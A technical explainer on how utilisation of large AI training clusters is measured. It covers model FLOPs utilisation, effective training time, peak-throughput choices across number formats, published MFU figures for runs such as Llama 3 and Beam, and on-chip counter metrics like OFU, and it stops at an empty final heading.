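# Measuring utilisation and scaling efficiency of very large AI training clusters

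## How a training cluster works and where its capacity goes

An AI training cluster is a set of a few hundred to several hundred thousand specialised chips that work together to train AI models. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, so engineers describe a cluster by how many of these operations its chips could do per second.

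No cluster reaches that figure. At any moment, some chips are out of order and others have no job to run. The rest spend part of their time waiting for data or redoing work after a crash. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical figure that becomes useful arithmetic. Scaling efficiency is the speed-up an operator gets from adding chips, divided by the speed-up that perfect scaling would give. Both affect what a model costs to train. Outsiders also use them to estimate how much computing went into a model, and those estimates matter for some AI laws and export rules.

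The research group Epoch AI measures a data centre's computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA's widely used H100 chips that would match its computing power. By this count, the largest AI data centre held about 100,000 in September 2024 and 760,000 by the end of May 2026. These figures are for whole sites, and a data centre can run many jobs at once or have several users, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The most detailed published measurements of single training runs cover runs on up to about 100,000 chips.

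### Accelerators and peak throughput

The chips in these clusters are accelerators, which are built to multiply large tables of numbers (matrices). The most common kinds are GPUs (graphics processing units), mostly from NVIDIA, and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion.

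Peak throughput is the FLOP/s a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy. It comes from the chip's specification, and no real training run reaches it.

A chip has a different peak speed for each number format, meaning the number of bits it uses to store a number. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up less silicon, so a designer can fit more of them on a chip. Shorter numbers also take less time to move in and out of memory, but they are less precise. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin GPU at 4 petaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 35 with 4-bit numbers. A utilisation figure therefore means little unless it states the number format. If a training run got a hypothetical 2 petaFLOP/s of useful work out of each Rubin GPU, that would be 50% of the 16-bit peak, 11% of the 8-bit peak and 6% of the 4-bit peak.

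NVIDIA's specification sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but this assumes sparsity, a feature that skips part of the multiplication when enough of the numbers are zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA says sparsity doubles the standard rate. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which lack such a pattern, and for these the H100's peak is about 989 teraFLOP/s. Dividing by the larger number therefore gives half the true utilisation.

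Many runs also mix formats. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes a test of an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA GB200. The recipe ran 96 of the model's matrix layers in 4 bits and kept another 16 layers in 16 bits for stability. Moving those 16 layers to 4 bits and dropping a preprocessing step together raised the speed by 21%, from 3,212 to 3,894 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A mixed run like this has no single correct peak, so whoever calculates its utilisation has to choose one.

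### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the cluster processes one batch of data. For recent language models, a batch is typically 4 to 60 million tokens, according to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's open guide to training on GPU clusters.

1. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers in order and compare the model's predictions with the actual text.
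2. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and calculate the gradients, which give the direction and the amount by which each parameter should change to reduce the error.
3. Chips that processed different parts of the batch exchange their gradients and add them up. Engineers call this exchange an AllReduce.
4. The optimiser, the algorithm that applies the gradients, updates the parameters, and the next step begins.

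In practice the third stage overlaps with the second, because chips can start sending the gradients of the last layers while they are still calculating those of the earlier ones. A normal step took around 20 seconds at Meta, on clusters of up to about 98,000 GPUs. According to Hugging Face, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was trained on 14 trillion tokens with a batch of about 60 million per step, which works out at roughly 230,000 steps for the full run.

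### How the chips share the work

Training uses many chips both for speed and for memory. Each parameter needs about 16 bytes during training, because the chips have to hold the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100. A model with 405 billion needs about 6,480 gigabytes, which would fill 81 H100s and leave no room for intermediate results.

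Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* lists four main ways of dividing the work, and large runs combine several of them:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The copies exchange gradients in every step so that they all make the same update. In a common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, the chips also divide the parameters among themselves and fetch them from one another when needed.
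- Tensor parallelism cuts up the matrices inside each layer, so that several chips compute one layer together. They have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers. The batch moves through the blocks in small portions, as on an assembly line, and the later chips idle until the first portion arrives.
- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". Different chips hold different experts, and the chips send each token to wherever its experts are.

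All four require chips to send data to one another, but they slow training by different amounts. Accelerators can send data and calculate at the same time, so the delay comes mainly from exposed communication, which Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, define as communication without simultaneous computation. Tensor parallelism is the hardest to overlap with calculation, since the next calculation needs the data in transit. The gradient exchange is easier to overlap. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter by Google researchers in the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that chips can carry it out whenever convenient during the backward pass, although it still becomes the bottleneck if it takes longer than the calculation. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective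 Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, report a similar pattern at Meta, where tensor-parallel exchanges are often fully exposed, expert and pipeline exchanges are partly hidden behind calculation, and data-parallel exchanges are often well hidden despite their large volume.

### Fast links and slow links

How quickly two chips can exchange data depends on where they are in the cluster. A typical H100 server holds eight GPUs, joined by NVIDIA's NVLink connections at 900 gigabytes per second per GPU. Newer designs extend these fast links across a whole rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack joins 72 GPUs at 3 terabytes per second each. The network that connects each GPU to the rest of the cluster provides 0.45 terabytes per second, about 15% of that.

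Distance adds further delay. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings, each divided into zones. Compared with a message within a rack, a message takes 7 times as long to arrive between racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. The links between zones and between buildings also have less capacity, by a ratio of 2.8 to 1, so if every GPU sent data across them at full speed, they could carry only about 36% of it.

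Engineers therefore divide the work to suit the wiring. They keep tensor parallelism on the fast links, because its delays are hard to hide, and let data parallelism span the long distances. In Meta's design, all the GPUs that share one copy of the model sit in the same zone or building, and only the gradient exchange between copies crosses from one building to another.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

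Ordinary training is synchronous, meaning that no chip starts a step until all of them have finished the previous one, because each step needs parameters that reflect every chip's gradients. Chips also wait for each other within a step. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) explains that most communication libraries make all the GPUs in a group synchronise before an exchange, so the others must wait for the slowest one, called the straggler.

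Delays spread from one form of parallelism to the next. One slow chip in a tensor-parallel group holds up its pipeline stage. The other stages of that pipeline then run out of work, that copy of the model finishes its gradients late, and all the other copies wait for them. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace this sequence in ByteDance's training jobs in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*.

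This gets worse as clusters grow, even if each chip is very reliable. If each chip had a one in 100,000 chance of stalling in any given step, independently of the others (again an invented figure), about 63% of steps on a cluster of 100,000 chips would contain at least one stall. Developers could let the fast chips carry on and ignore late gradients, but Lin and colleagues note that few do so, because they worry about the effect on the model's accuracy.

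A chip that fails outright stops the whole job. Training can then resume from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the training state (the parameters, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the data). The operator replaces the faulty machine, every chip loads the latest checkpoint, and the cluster repeats whatever it did since that checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce this repeated work, but saving them can take time away from training.

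### The chain of fractions

All these losses fit into one formula:

useful compute = number of chips × peak throughput × time × share available × share allocated × ETTR × MFU

The share available is the fraction of time the hardware is healthy and ready for work. The share allocated is the fraction of available time in which chips belong to a job that has all the chips it needs. The effective training time ratio (ETTR) is the fraction of a job's running time in which training makes lasting progress. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the arithmetic the model requires per second divided by the peak throughput of the job's chips.

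The four fractions can be multiplied because each is a share of what remains after the one before it. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) also multiplies fractions, using three "goodputs". Scheduling goodput is the chip-time in which jobs have all their chips at once, divided by the total capacity of the fleet (all the accelerators an organisation holds). Runtime goodput is the fraction of that chip-time whose results reached a checkpoint. Program goodput is the time a job would need at peak throughput, divided by the time it took. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from Ai2, a non-profit AI institute that runs several thousand GPUs, separates availability from occupancy but uses a single term, utilization, for everything that happens inside a job.

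The table applies the formula to a cluster of 100,000 chips. All the percentages are invented round numbers, and the terms match only approximately.

| Fraction | Invented value | Equivalent chips left | Belongs to | Term in Wongpanich and colleagues | Term in Ai2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share available | 0.95 | 95,000 | fleet | scheduling goodput | availability |
| Share allocated | 0.90 | 85,500 | fleet | scheduling goodput | occupancy |
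| ETTR | 0.90 | 76,950 | run | runtime goodput | utilization |
| MFU | 0.40 | 30,780 | run | program goodput | utilization |

About 31% of peak remains. If each chip has a peak of 1 petaFLOP/s, roughly that of an H100 at 16 bits, the cluster could in theory do 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, but it delivers 8 × 10²⁵. Low MFU causes by far the largest loss here. But because the fractions multiply, the same proportional gain in any of them raises output equally. Raising MFU from 0.40 to 0.44 adds 10% to the output, and so does raising ETTR from 0.90 to 0.99.

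The first two fractions describe a fleet, and the last two describe a single run. For one run, the calculation starts from the number of chips in the job and uses only ETTR and MFU, which gives 36% in the example. For a fleet, all four fractions apply, and the last two have to be averaged over every job, weighted by chip-time. Many of those jobs are small experiments or serve users instead of training models, and some do no work at all. Ai2 found that its researchers were running empty jobs on GPUs to keep them available for debugging, which left those GPUs fully allocated but computing nothing.

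So the owner of the invented cluster could correctly publish 90%, 40%, 36% or 31% as its efficiency, because each figure measures something different. Published figures often cover only one factor in overall efficiency. For example, Salpekar and colleagues report an effective training time of 95% to 97% for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, but this measures only the share of time in which training advanced. Assuming an MFU of 40%, the job would have used about 38% of its chips' peak.

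Combining figures from different publications can instead count the same loss twice. If a company averages MFU over a whole run, including crashes and restarts, its MFU already includes the losses that ETTR measures, so multiplying the two understates the useful compute. Time spent waiting for a replacement server is also counted twice if it lowers both the share allocated and the ETTR.

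## Model FLOPs utilisation and how it is calculated

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the usual measure of how efficiently a training run uses its chips, and low MFU caused the largest loss in the invented cluster above. Google researchers introduced it in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Most earlier reports gave hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU), which is all the arithmetic the chips execute per second, divided by their peak throughput. According to an NVIDIA technical post (2026), the measure changed because HFU includes repeated work, so it can rise without training getting any faster.

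### Why repeated work distorts HFU

The repeated work comes from a way of saving memory. In the forward pass, every layer produces intermediate results, the activations, which the backward pass needs again later. If they do not all fit in memory, the chips can discard most of them and calculate them a second time during the backward pass. Engineers call this activation recomputation, rematerialisation or activation checkpointing. (The last name has nothing to do with the checkpoints from which a run restarts after a crash.)

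A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. A normal training step therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and a step with full recomputation takes about as much as four, because the chips run the forward pass twice. HFU includes all four, while MFU includes only the three that the model requires.

A test in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) shows how much the choice between MFU and HFU matters. The baseline recomputed all activations. The improved version recomputed only those parts of each layer that need a lot of memory but little arithmetic, and it divided the remaining activations among more chips. With a trillion-parameter model on 512 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the time for a training step fell from 94.4 seconds to 71.5, so throughput rose by 32%. MFU rose from about 43% to 56.3%, but HFU was 57.0% in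 the improved version and, judging by the step times, about 57% in the baseline.

Developers still trade speed for memory in this way. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, measured the trade-off on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs using Ai2's training software. Recomputing every layer cut peak memory use by 25% and throughput by 21%. They accept the slowdown for their largest models, which would not fit in memory otherwise.

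### The formula

For a training job, MFU works out as:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak throughput per chip)

Tokens per second come from the training log and peak throughput from the chip's specification. FLOP per token has to come from the design of the model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the expression from the PaLM paper:

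FLOP per token ≈ 6N + 12LHQT

N is the number of parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass does the same amount of work twice, once to find the gradients of the parameters and once to pass the error back to the previous layer. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

The other term covers attention, the part of a language model in which each token draws information from other tokens in the text. Attention multiplies tokens with one another instead of with parameters, so 6N doesn't include it. For each token, a layer first computes how relevant each of the T tokens in the sequence is, then adds up their contents, weighted by relevance. Each of these two steps takes 2HQT FLOP in the forward pass, where H is the number of attention heads (units that work side by side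 in a layer) and Q is the size of each head. The backward pass brings the total from 4HQT to 12HQT per layer, or 12LHQT for a model with L layers.

For a whole run on D tokens, the parameter term alone gives 6ND, the most common estimate of training compute.

Both terms cover only matrix multiplication. Models also normalise numbers and apply simple functions to them, which adds few FLOP but can take a lot of time. NVIDIA cites a 2021 analysis of BERT, an early language model, in which matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the FLOP but only 61% of the running time. A chip can therefore be busy all the time and still have a low MFU. An engineer cannot tell from MFU alone whether the lost time went to these small operations, to communication or to idling.

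### A worked example

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* also includes a small test for which all the raw numbers are available. Eight A100s, each with a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 48 layers and a width (H × Q) of 6,144. Each step processed four sequences of 2,048 tokens and took 1.10 seconds.

1. Speed: 4 × 2,048 / 1.10 = 7,447 tokens per second.
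2. Parameter term: 6 × 22 billion = 132 billion FLOP per token.
3. Attention term: 12 × 48 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 7.2 billion FLOP per token.
4. Useful arithmetic: 7,447 × 139.2 billion = about 1,037 teraFLOP/s.
5. Peak of the eight chips: 8 × 312 = 2,496 teraFLOP/s.
6. MFU: 1,037 / 2,496 = 41.5%.

This matches the published MFU. The published HFU is 43.7%, because the chips recomputed some activations.

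### What to count as required work

The attention term was small in that example, but its share depends on the model's shape and the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies the full formula to a model with about 7.5 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the total is 57.9 billion FLOP per token, of which attention accounts for 12.9 billion, or 22%. If an engineer who counted attention reported an MFU of 40% for such a run, one who left it out would report 31%.

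*ForgeTrain* (2026) puts attention at 18.8% of the FLOP in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 26.5% in one with 130 million. The share is usually smaller in larger models, because the number of parameters grows with the square of a layer's width, while attention's FLOP grow only in proportion to the width. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention made up about 2% of the FLOP during the main training phase of Beam, a large mixture-of-experts model built by Reflection. Reflection leaves attention out of its MFU calculation.

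Leaving out the attention term has a bigger effect when the texts are long. Reflection later trained Beam on longer contexts, and its MFU fell to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Part of that fall probably comes from attention work that the chips did but the formula didn't count. PaLM's attention term can also overcount, because it includes every pair of tokens in a sequence, while most language models let a token draw only on earlier ones. Counting only those pairs would roughly halve the term.

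For mixture-of-experts models, N should be the number of active parameters, which are those used for each token, because the other experts do no arithmetic for that token. Beam stores 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion per token. Using the total count would raise its reported MFU from 21% to 450%.

*MoE-CAP* (2025) proposes a "sparse" MFU for mixture-of-experts models, which includes the experts that a token passes through and the router, the small component that chooses them. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training and serving systems, also uses active parameters but falls back on the total if the active count is missing. The FLOP count can still be wrong even when the right experts are included. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA job whose reported MFU fell from 54% to 18% when engineers corrected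 the FLOP count for its expert layers. Counters on the chips had exposed the error.

### Which peak to divide by

NVIDIA's specifications for newer chips such as the H100 often assume sparsity, so the dense peak has to be calculated. For the GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* starts from the 360 petaFLOP/s that NVIDIA specifies for 16-bit arithmetic on a rack of 72 GPUs. Dividing by 72, and by 2 to remove the effect of sparsity, gives 2,500 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

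Researchers also call mixture-of-experts models "sparse", which can cause confusion about which peak to use. The dense peak is still the right one because, as Tao and colleagues point out, choosing a few experts does not put zeros into the experts' own matrices.

In practice, a GPU cannot sustain even its dense peak, because it slows its clock to stay within its limits on power and temperature. Pedersen and colleagues derive the H100's dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s by multiplying 132 processor blocks by 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second. When they ran large matrix multiplications on an H100 without a break, the clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, which would allow at most about 731 teraFLOP/s.

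Some researchers also give utilisation as a percentage of the highest speed that anyone has measured for matrix multiplication on the chip. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 128 H100s, which averaged 558 teraFLOP/s each. This is 56% of the specified 989 teraFLOP/s, but 70% of 794.5 teraFLOP/s, the highest achievable speed according to an open engineering handbook.

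O'Brien and colleagues call both percentages MFU, but by PaLM's definition they are closer to HFU. The researchers count 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, mainly because of activation recomputation. A full run covered 550 billion tokens and took 15,632 GPU-hours. With 6ND, that works out at 402 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 41% of the specified peak, instead of 56% or 70%.

### Runs that mix number formats

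Tao and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 trillion parameters using a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and reached 858 teraFLOP/s per B300. They divide this by the chip's 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s and report an MFU of 38.1%. Dividing by the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, would give 19%. Neither percentage measures how fully the run used the hardware, because each peak applies to only part of the arithmetic.

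For such cases, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak:

effective peak = (F₁ + F₂ + …) / (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

Each F is the number of FLOP done in one format, and each P is the chip's peak for that format. The denominator is the time the chip would need running each part at its peak, so the result is total FLOP divided by the shortest possible time. This is the harmonic mean of the peaks, weighted by FLOP. It is lower than the arithmetic mean with the same weights because the slower format takes a larger share of the time than of the FLOP.

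Suppose an H100 does half its FLOP in 16 bits, with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, and half in 8 bits, with a peak of 1,978. Its effective peak is the harmonic mean of the two, 1,319, rather than the ordinary average, 1,484. If the chip does 400 teraFLOP/s of useful work, its MFU is 30%. If the operator switches everything to 16 bits and the speed stays at 400, the effective peak drops to 989 and MFU rises to 40%, although training is no faster.

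NVIDIA saw reported MFU rise without a matching gain in speed on a run using 6,144 GB200s. The run normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but engineers switched to 16 bits alone several times while looking for faults. Throughput stayed roughly constant because the run had been getting little benefit from the faster formats. MFU rose because the same throughput was a larger share of the lower 16-bit peak.

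The alternative is to divide by the 16-bit peak whatever the format, as Tao and colleagues do. MFU then rises and falls with training speed for a given model and chip, but it no longer measures how busy the chip's fastest circuits are, a limitation that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* states for its own 4-bit results. A run mostly in 4 bits could in principle exceed 100% MFU.

### Beam and other published figures

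Beam is one of the largest recent training runs for which a developer has published both the MFU and the numbers behind it. Reflection trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 GPUs in NVIDIA's GB300 racks. The training mainly used 16-bit arithmetic, and Reflection calculates MFU using a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, the figure for a version of the B300 called Max-Q. The MFU percentages would be a tenth lower if Reflection used the GB200's peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s.

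MFU was 21% in steady state but 18% over all the steps the cluster executed, because of restarts. After each restart, the job took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal MFU, and sometimes it crashed again before then.

Neither percentage includes the time when no steps ran. Over the full 21.9 days of the run, utilisation was 13%, because Beam needed 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its GPUs could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ at peak. As a check, Reflection reports that 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that counted towards the final model, and 77% of 18% is 14%. The rest of the run includes 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work.

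MFU also depends on which chips are counted. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the job and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important work in the meantime. The MFU calculation excludes these spares.

Older runs often had higher figures. PaLM reached 46%, also on 6,144 chips (Google's TPU v4), according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which advises developers to aim for more than 40%. In 2024, Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. *Mecellem Models* (2026) gives about 20%, at the low end of the recent figures, for further training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Turkish legal texts.

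| Run | Chip | Number of chips | MFU | Peak in the denominator | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | H100 | 8,192 | 43% | 16-bit | unspecified |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | H100 | 16,384 | 41% | 16-bit | unspecified |
| Llama 3 405B, sequences of 131,072 tokens (2024) | H100 | 16,384 | 38% | 16-bit | unspecified |
| 6.9 billion parameters, O'Brien and colleagues | H100 | 128 | 56% as published, 41% with 6ND | 16-bit | average of all runs |
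| 1.7 billion parameters, *Mecellem Models* | H100 | up to 400 | 20.3–20.7% | 16-bit | median, without checkpointing and validation |
| 12.9 billion parameters, Tao and colleagues | B300 | 16 | 40.1% | 16-bit | highest rate observed |
| 296 billion parameters, Tao and colleagues | B300 | 512 | 34.1% | 16-bit | highest rate observed |
| 1.2 trillion parameters, Tao and colleagues | B300 | 512 | 38.1% | 16-bit, for a run partly in 8 bits | highest rate observed |
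| Beam, main training phase, Reflection | GB300 | 6,144 | 21% | 16-bit | steady state |
| Beam, main training phase, Reflection | GB300 | 6,144 | 18% | 16-bit | all executed steps |

### Why the rows cannot be ranked

The time windows alone can change how the figures rank. Tao and colleagues list the highest rate they saw for each configuration. Their 104-billion-parameter model reached 855 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 38% utilisation. Two more launches with identical settings reached 781 and 740 teraFLOP/s, or 35% and 33%, and the researchers did not find out why. Their listed runs also sent tokens to experts at random, which avoids the shifting imbalances of a learned router. When they let the router learn in a 41-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 9%.

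*CCL-Bench 1.0* uses an even narrower time window. For TPUs, it divides only by the time spent running operations whose FLOPs are counted, so waiting between those operations does not lower the calculated utilisation.

The models also differ. A mixture-of-experts model must store, update and synchronise all its parameters, but MFU counts only the active ones. In early tests by Tao and colleagues, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed. Llama 3 405B had no experts to exchange tokens between, so its higher MFU does not show that Meta's engineers did better work than Reflection's.

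Published runs are also a biased sample, because developers tend to write about runs they have tuned carefully. Pedersen and colleagues looked at 608 ordinary training jobs run by a research group on H100s, and the average MFU the jobs reported was 25%.

### MFU, cost and quality

Training with a high MFU can still be expensive, because MFU does not account for chip prices. Each of Beam's GPUs did about 470 teraFLOP/s of useful work, or 21% of its 2,250 teraFLOP/s peak. Llama 3's GPUs had roughly twice the MFU but did 380 to 430 teraFLOP/s each, because an H100 has less than half the peak throughput. Which of the two did more arithmetic per dollar depends on the price of each chip.

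The amount of arithmetic a model needs matters even more. A model that used all of Beam's 501 billion parameters for every token would need 21 times as many FLOP. If it ran at twice Beam's MFU on the same chips, it would still take nearly 11 times as many chip-hours to process the same text. It might learn more from that text, but MFU does not measure whether that would be worth the extra chip-hours.

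*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares designs by dividing the FLOP each model requires by its MFU, which gives a quantity proportional to chip-hours. In a test of four mixture-of-experts models, one had the lowest prediction error for a given number of required FLOP through much of the run, but another had the lowest error for a given number of chip-hours in the later part. Choosing a model by required FLOP alone or by MFU alone can therefore be a mistake.

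Developers can also raise MFU in ways that slow learning. Larger batches give each chip more work between exchanges of data. When Tao and colleagues increased the batch for one model from about 17 million to 25 million tokens, along with the amount each GPU processed at once, throughput rose from 821 to 841 teraFLOP/s per GPU. But beyond a certain batch size, which varies between models and over the course of training, each extra token in a batch improves the model less. A run with an even larger batch could have a higher MFU and still need more chip-hours to reach the same quality.

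## Measuring utilisation with counters on the chip

To calculate MFU, a team has to work out how many FLOP the model needs per token and add code that reports the result, which many teams never do. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of large clusters inside NVIDIA, workloads that reported MFU accounted for only about 20% of GPU-hours. The other 80% had no efficiency figure.

Engineers can instead measure the arithmetic on the chip. A profiler, a tool that records a program's operations in detail, can count the FLOP directly, but according to NVIDIA this slows the job too much for routine monitoring. GPUs also have simpler counters that can run all the time with almost no overhead. Pedersen and colleagues combine two of these into an estimate of MFU that needs no information about the model. They called it overall FLOP utilisation (OFU), and NVIDIA renamed it tensor FLOP utilisation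 (TFU) in December 2026.

### What the standard monitoring figures mean

Most monitoring tools display a percentage called "GPU utilisation". NVIDIA's documentation page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running, however little work the kernel did. Exchanges of data between GPUs usually run as kernels too, so a GPU that is waiting for a straggler can register as fully utilised.

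*GPU Utilization is a Misleading Metric* (Baviskar, 2025) describes a company whose language-model training ran at 100% GPU utilisation but only about 20% MFU. Engineers merged several small operations into single kernels and changed how the GPUs shared the work, which raised MFU to 38%. GPU utilisation could not reflect the improvement because it was already at 100%.

SM activity is more informative than GPU utilisation. An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the processor blocks that do its calculations. SM activity is the fraction of time an SM has work assigned to it, averaged over all SMs. In an example from Baviskar, a kernel that runs continuously on a single SM gives 100% GPU utilisation but only 0.7% SM activity. But an SM still counts as active while its work waits for data from memory, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a guide to its monitoring software. The guide describes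 SM activity of at least 80% as necessary but not sufficient for effective use of a GPU.

Tensor-pipe activity, the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working, comes closest to MFU. Tensor cores are circuits that only multiply matrices, and each SM contains them alongside general-purpose circuits. In one clock cycle, an H100's SM can do 4,096 FLOP on 16-bit numbers in its tensor cores, but only 256 FLOP on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose circuits. Nearly all the arithmetic in AI training therefore runs on the tensor cores. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, show a GPU at 100% utilisation whose tensor cores were idle.

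| Figure | What it measures | What can still be wrong at a high value |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | time with at least one kernel running | most of the chip is idle |
| SM activity | time with work assigned to an SM, averaged over all SMs | the work is waiting for memory |
| Tensor-pipe activity | clock cycles in which the tensor cores work | the clock is slow, or the arithmetic is not useful |
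| OFU | tensor-pipe activity, adjusted for clock speed | the arithmetic is not useful |

### How OFU works

The formula is:

OFU = tensor-pipe activity × (actual clock / maximum clock)

Tensor-pipe activity approximates the FLOP a chip does per clock cycle, divided by the most it could do per cycle. But MFU compares FLOP per second, and its peak throughput is calculated at the maximum clock speed. When the chip slows its clock to limit power or heat, it can still do as much work per cycle, but it runs fewer cycles per second. Multiplying tensor-pipe activity by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum corrects for this.

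Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active in 40% of cycles and the clock averages 1,350 MHz (million cycles per second). The tensor cores' maximum clock is 1,830 MHz, so OFU is 0.40 × 1,350 / 1,830 = 29.5%. The 16-bit peak is 989 teraFLOP/s, so this corresponds to about 292 teraFLOP/s.

The adjustment can be large. NVIDIA supplies a matrix-multiplication program for checking the counters. In a sample run on an A100, tensor-pipe activity was about 93%, but the program measured only about 253 teraFLOP/s, or 81% of the chip's peak of 312. A clock 13% below its maximum would account for the difference.

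OFU does not need the effective peak that MFU requires for runs with mixed number formats. Tensor cores that are active in 30% of cycles at full clock speed are at 30% of their capacity, whether they process 4-bit or 16-bit numbers. But OFU has the same drawback as MFU with an effective peak. It also rose when engineers switched the run on 6,144 GB200s to 16-bit numbers alone, because the same work kept the tensor cores busy for longer.

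### What OFU counts and MFU leaves out

OFU includes everything the tensor cores do, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model for generating images and video on 256 GB200s, the job's reported MFU was 26%, but OFU was 34%. Pedersen and colleagues traced the gap to activation recomputation, which the job's FLOP formula did not include. When they added it, the reported figure rose to 33%. By PaLM's definition, though, the correct MFU was 26%, and the 33% figure was HFU.

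Real improvements therefore may not show up in OFU. In the 2022 test described above, cutting recomputation made training much faster but left HFU almost unchanged, and it would probably have left OFU almost unchanged too.

OFU also includes training steps that a job loses in a crash and has to repeat. MFU can include them too, depending on the time window, and Beam's MFU of 18% did.

### Sources of error

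Some of the extra arithmetic comes from padding. Kernels divide a matrix into tiles of a fixed size, and if the matrix doesn't divide evenly, they fill the rest of the last tiles with zeros and multiply those as well. For example, a kernel with 256 × 128 tiles would pad a 4,100 × 4,100 result matrix to 4,352 × 4,224, which adds 9.4% to the work. Some kernels also process tiles in groups and round up again to fill the last group.

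Pedersen and colleagues measured this overhead on H100 and GB200 GPUs. For square matrices at least 4,096 wide whose width was a multiple of 128, the extra work averaged 2% to 3% and reached about 9%. For randomly chosen widths above 4,096, it averaged around 5% and reached about 12%. It could exceed 50% for matrices less than 512 wide, but large models rarely use matrices that small.

Clock readings add some noise because each is taken at a single moment, whereas the activity counter averages over a whole interval. On an H100 repeating the same multiplication, the clock varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. This noise matters for individual readings but largely disappears from averages over several minutes. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, reading the counters every 30 seconds instead of every second changed average OFU by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

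Using the wrong maximum clock can cause a larger error. The H100's general maximum is 1,980 MHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats common in AI training. Dividing by 1,980 makes the OFU 7.6% too low, or 27.3% instead of 29.5% in the example above. NVIDIA has not published a separate tensor-core clock for the GB200, so Pedersen and colleagues use the general maximum of 2,062 MHz, which reproduces the chip's specified peak.

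Finally, OFU leaves out arithmetic done outside the tensor cores. This hardly affects the comparison with MFU, which also normally counts only matrix multiplication. But a program that multiplies its matrices in the general-purpose circuits would have an OFU close to zero, however hard the chip was working.

### Tests with single matrix multiplications

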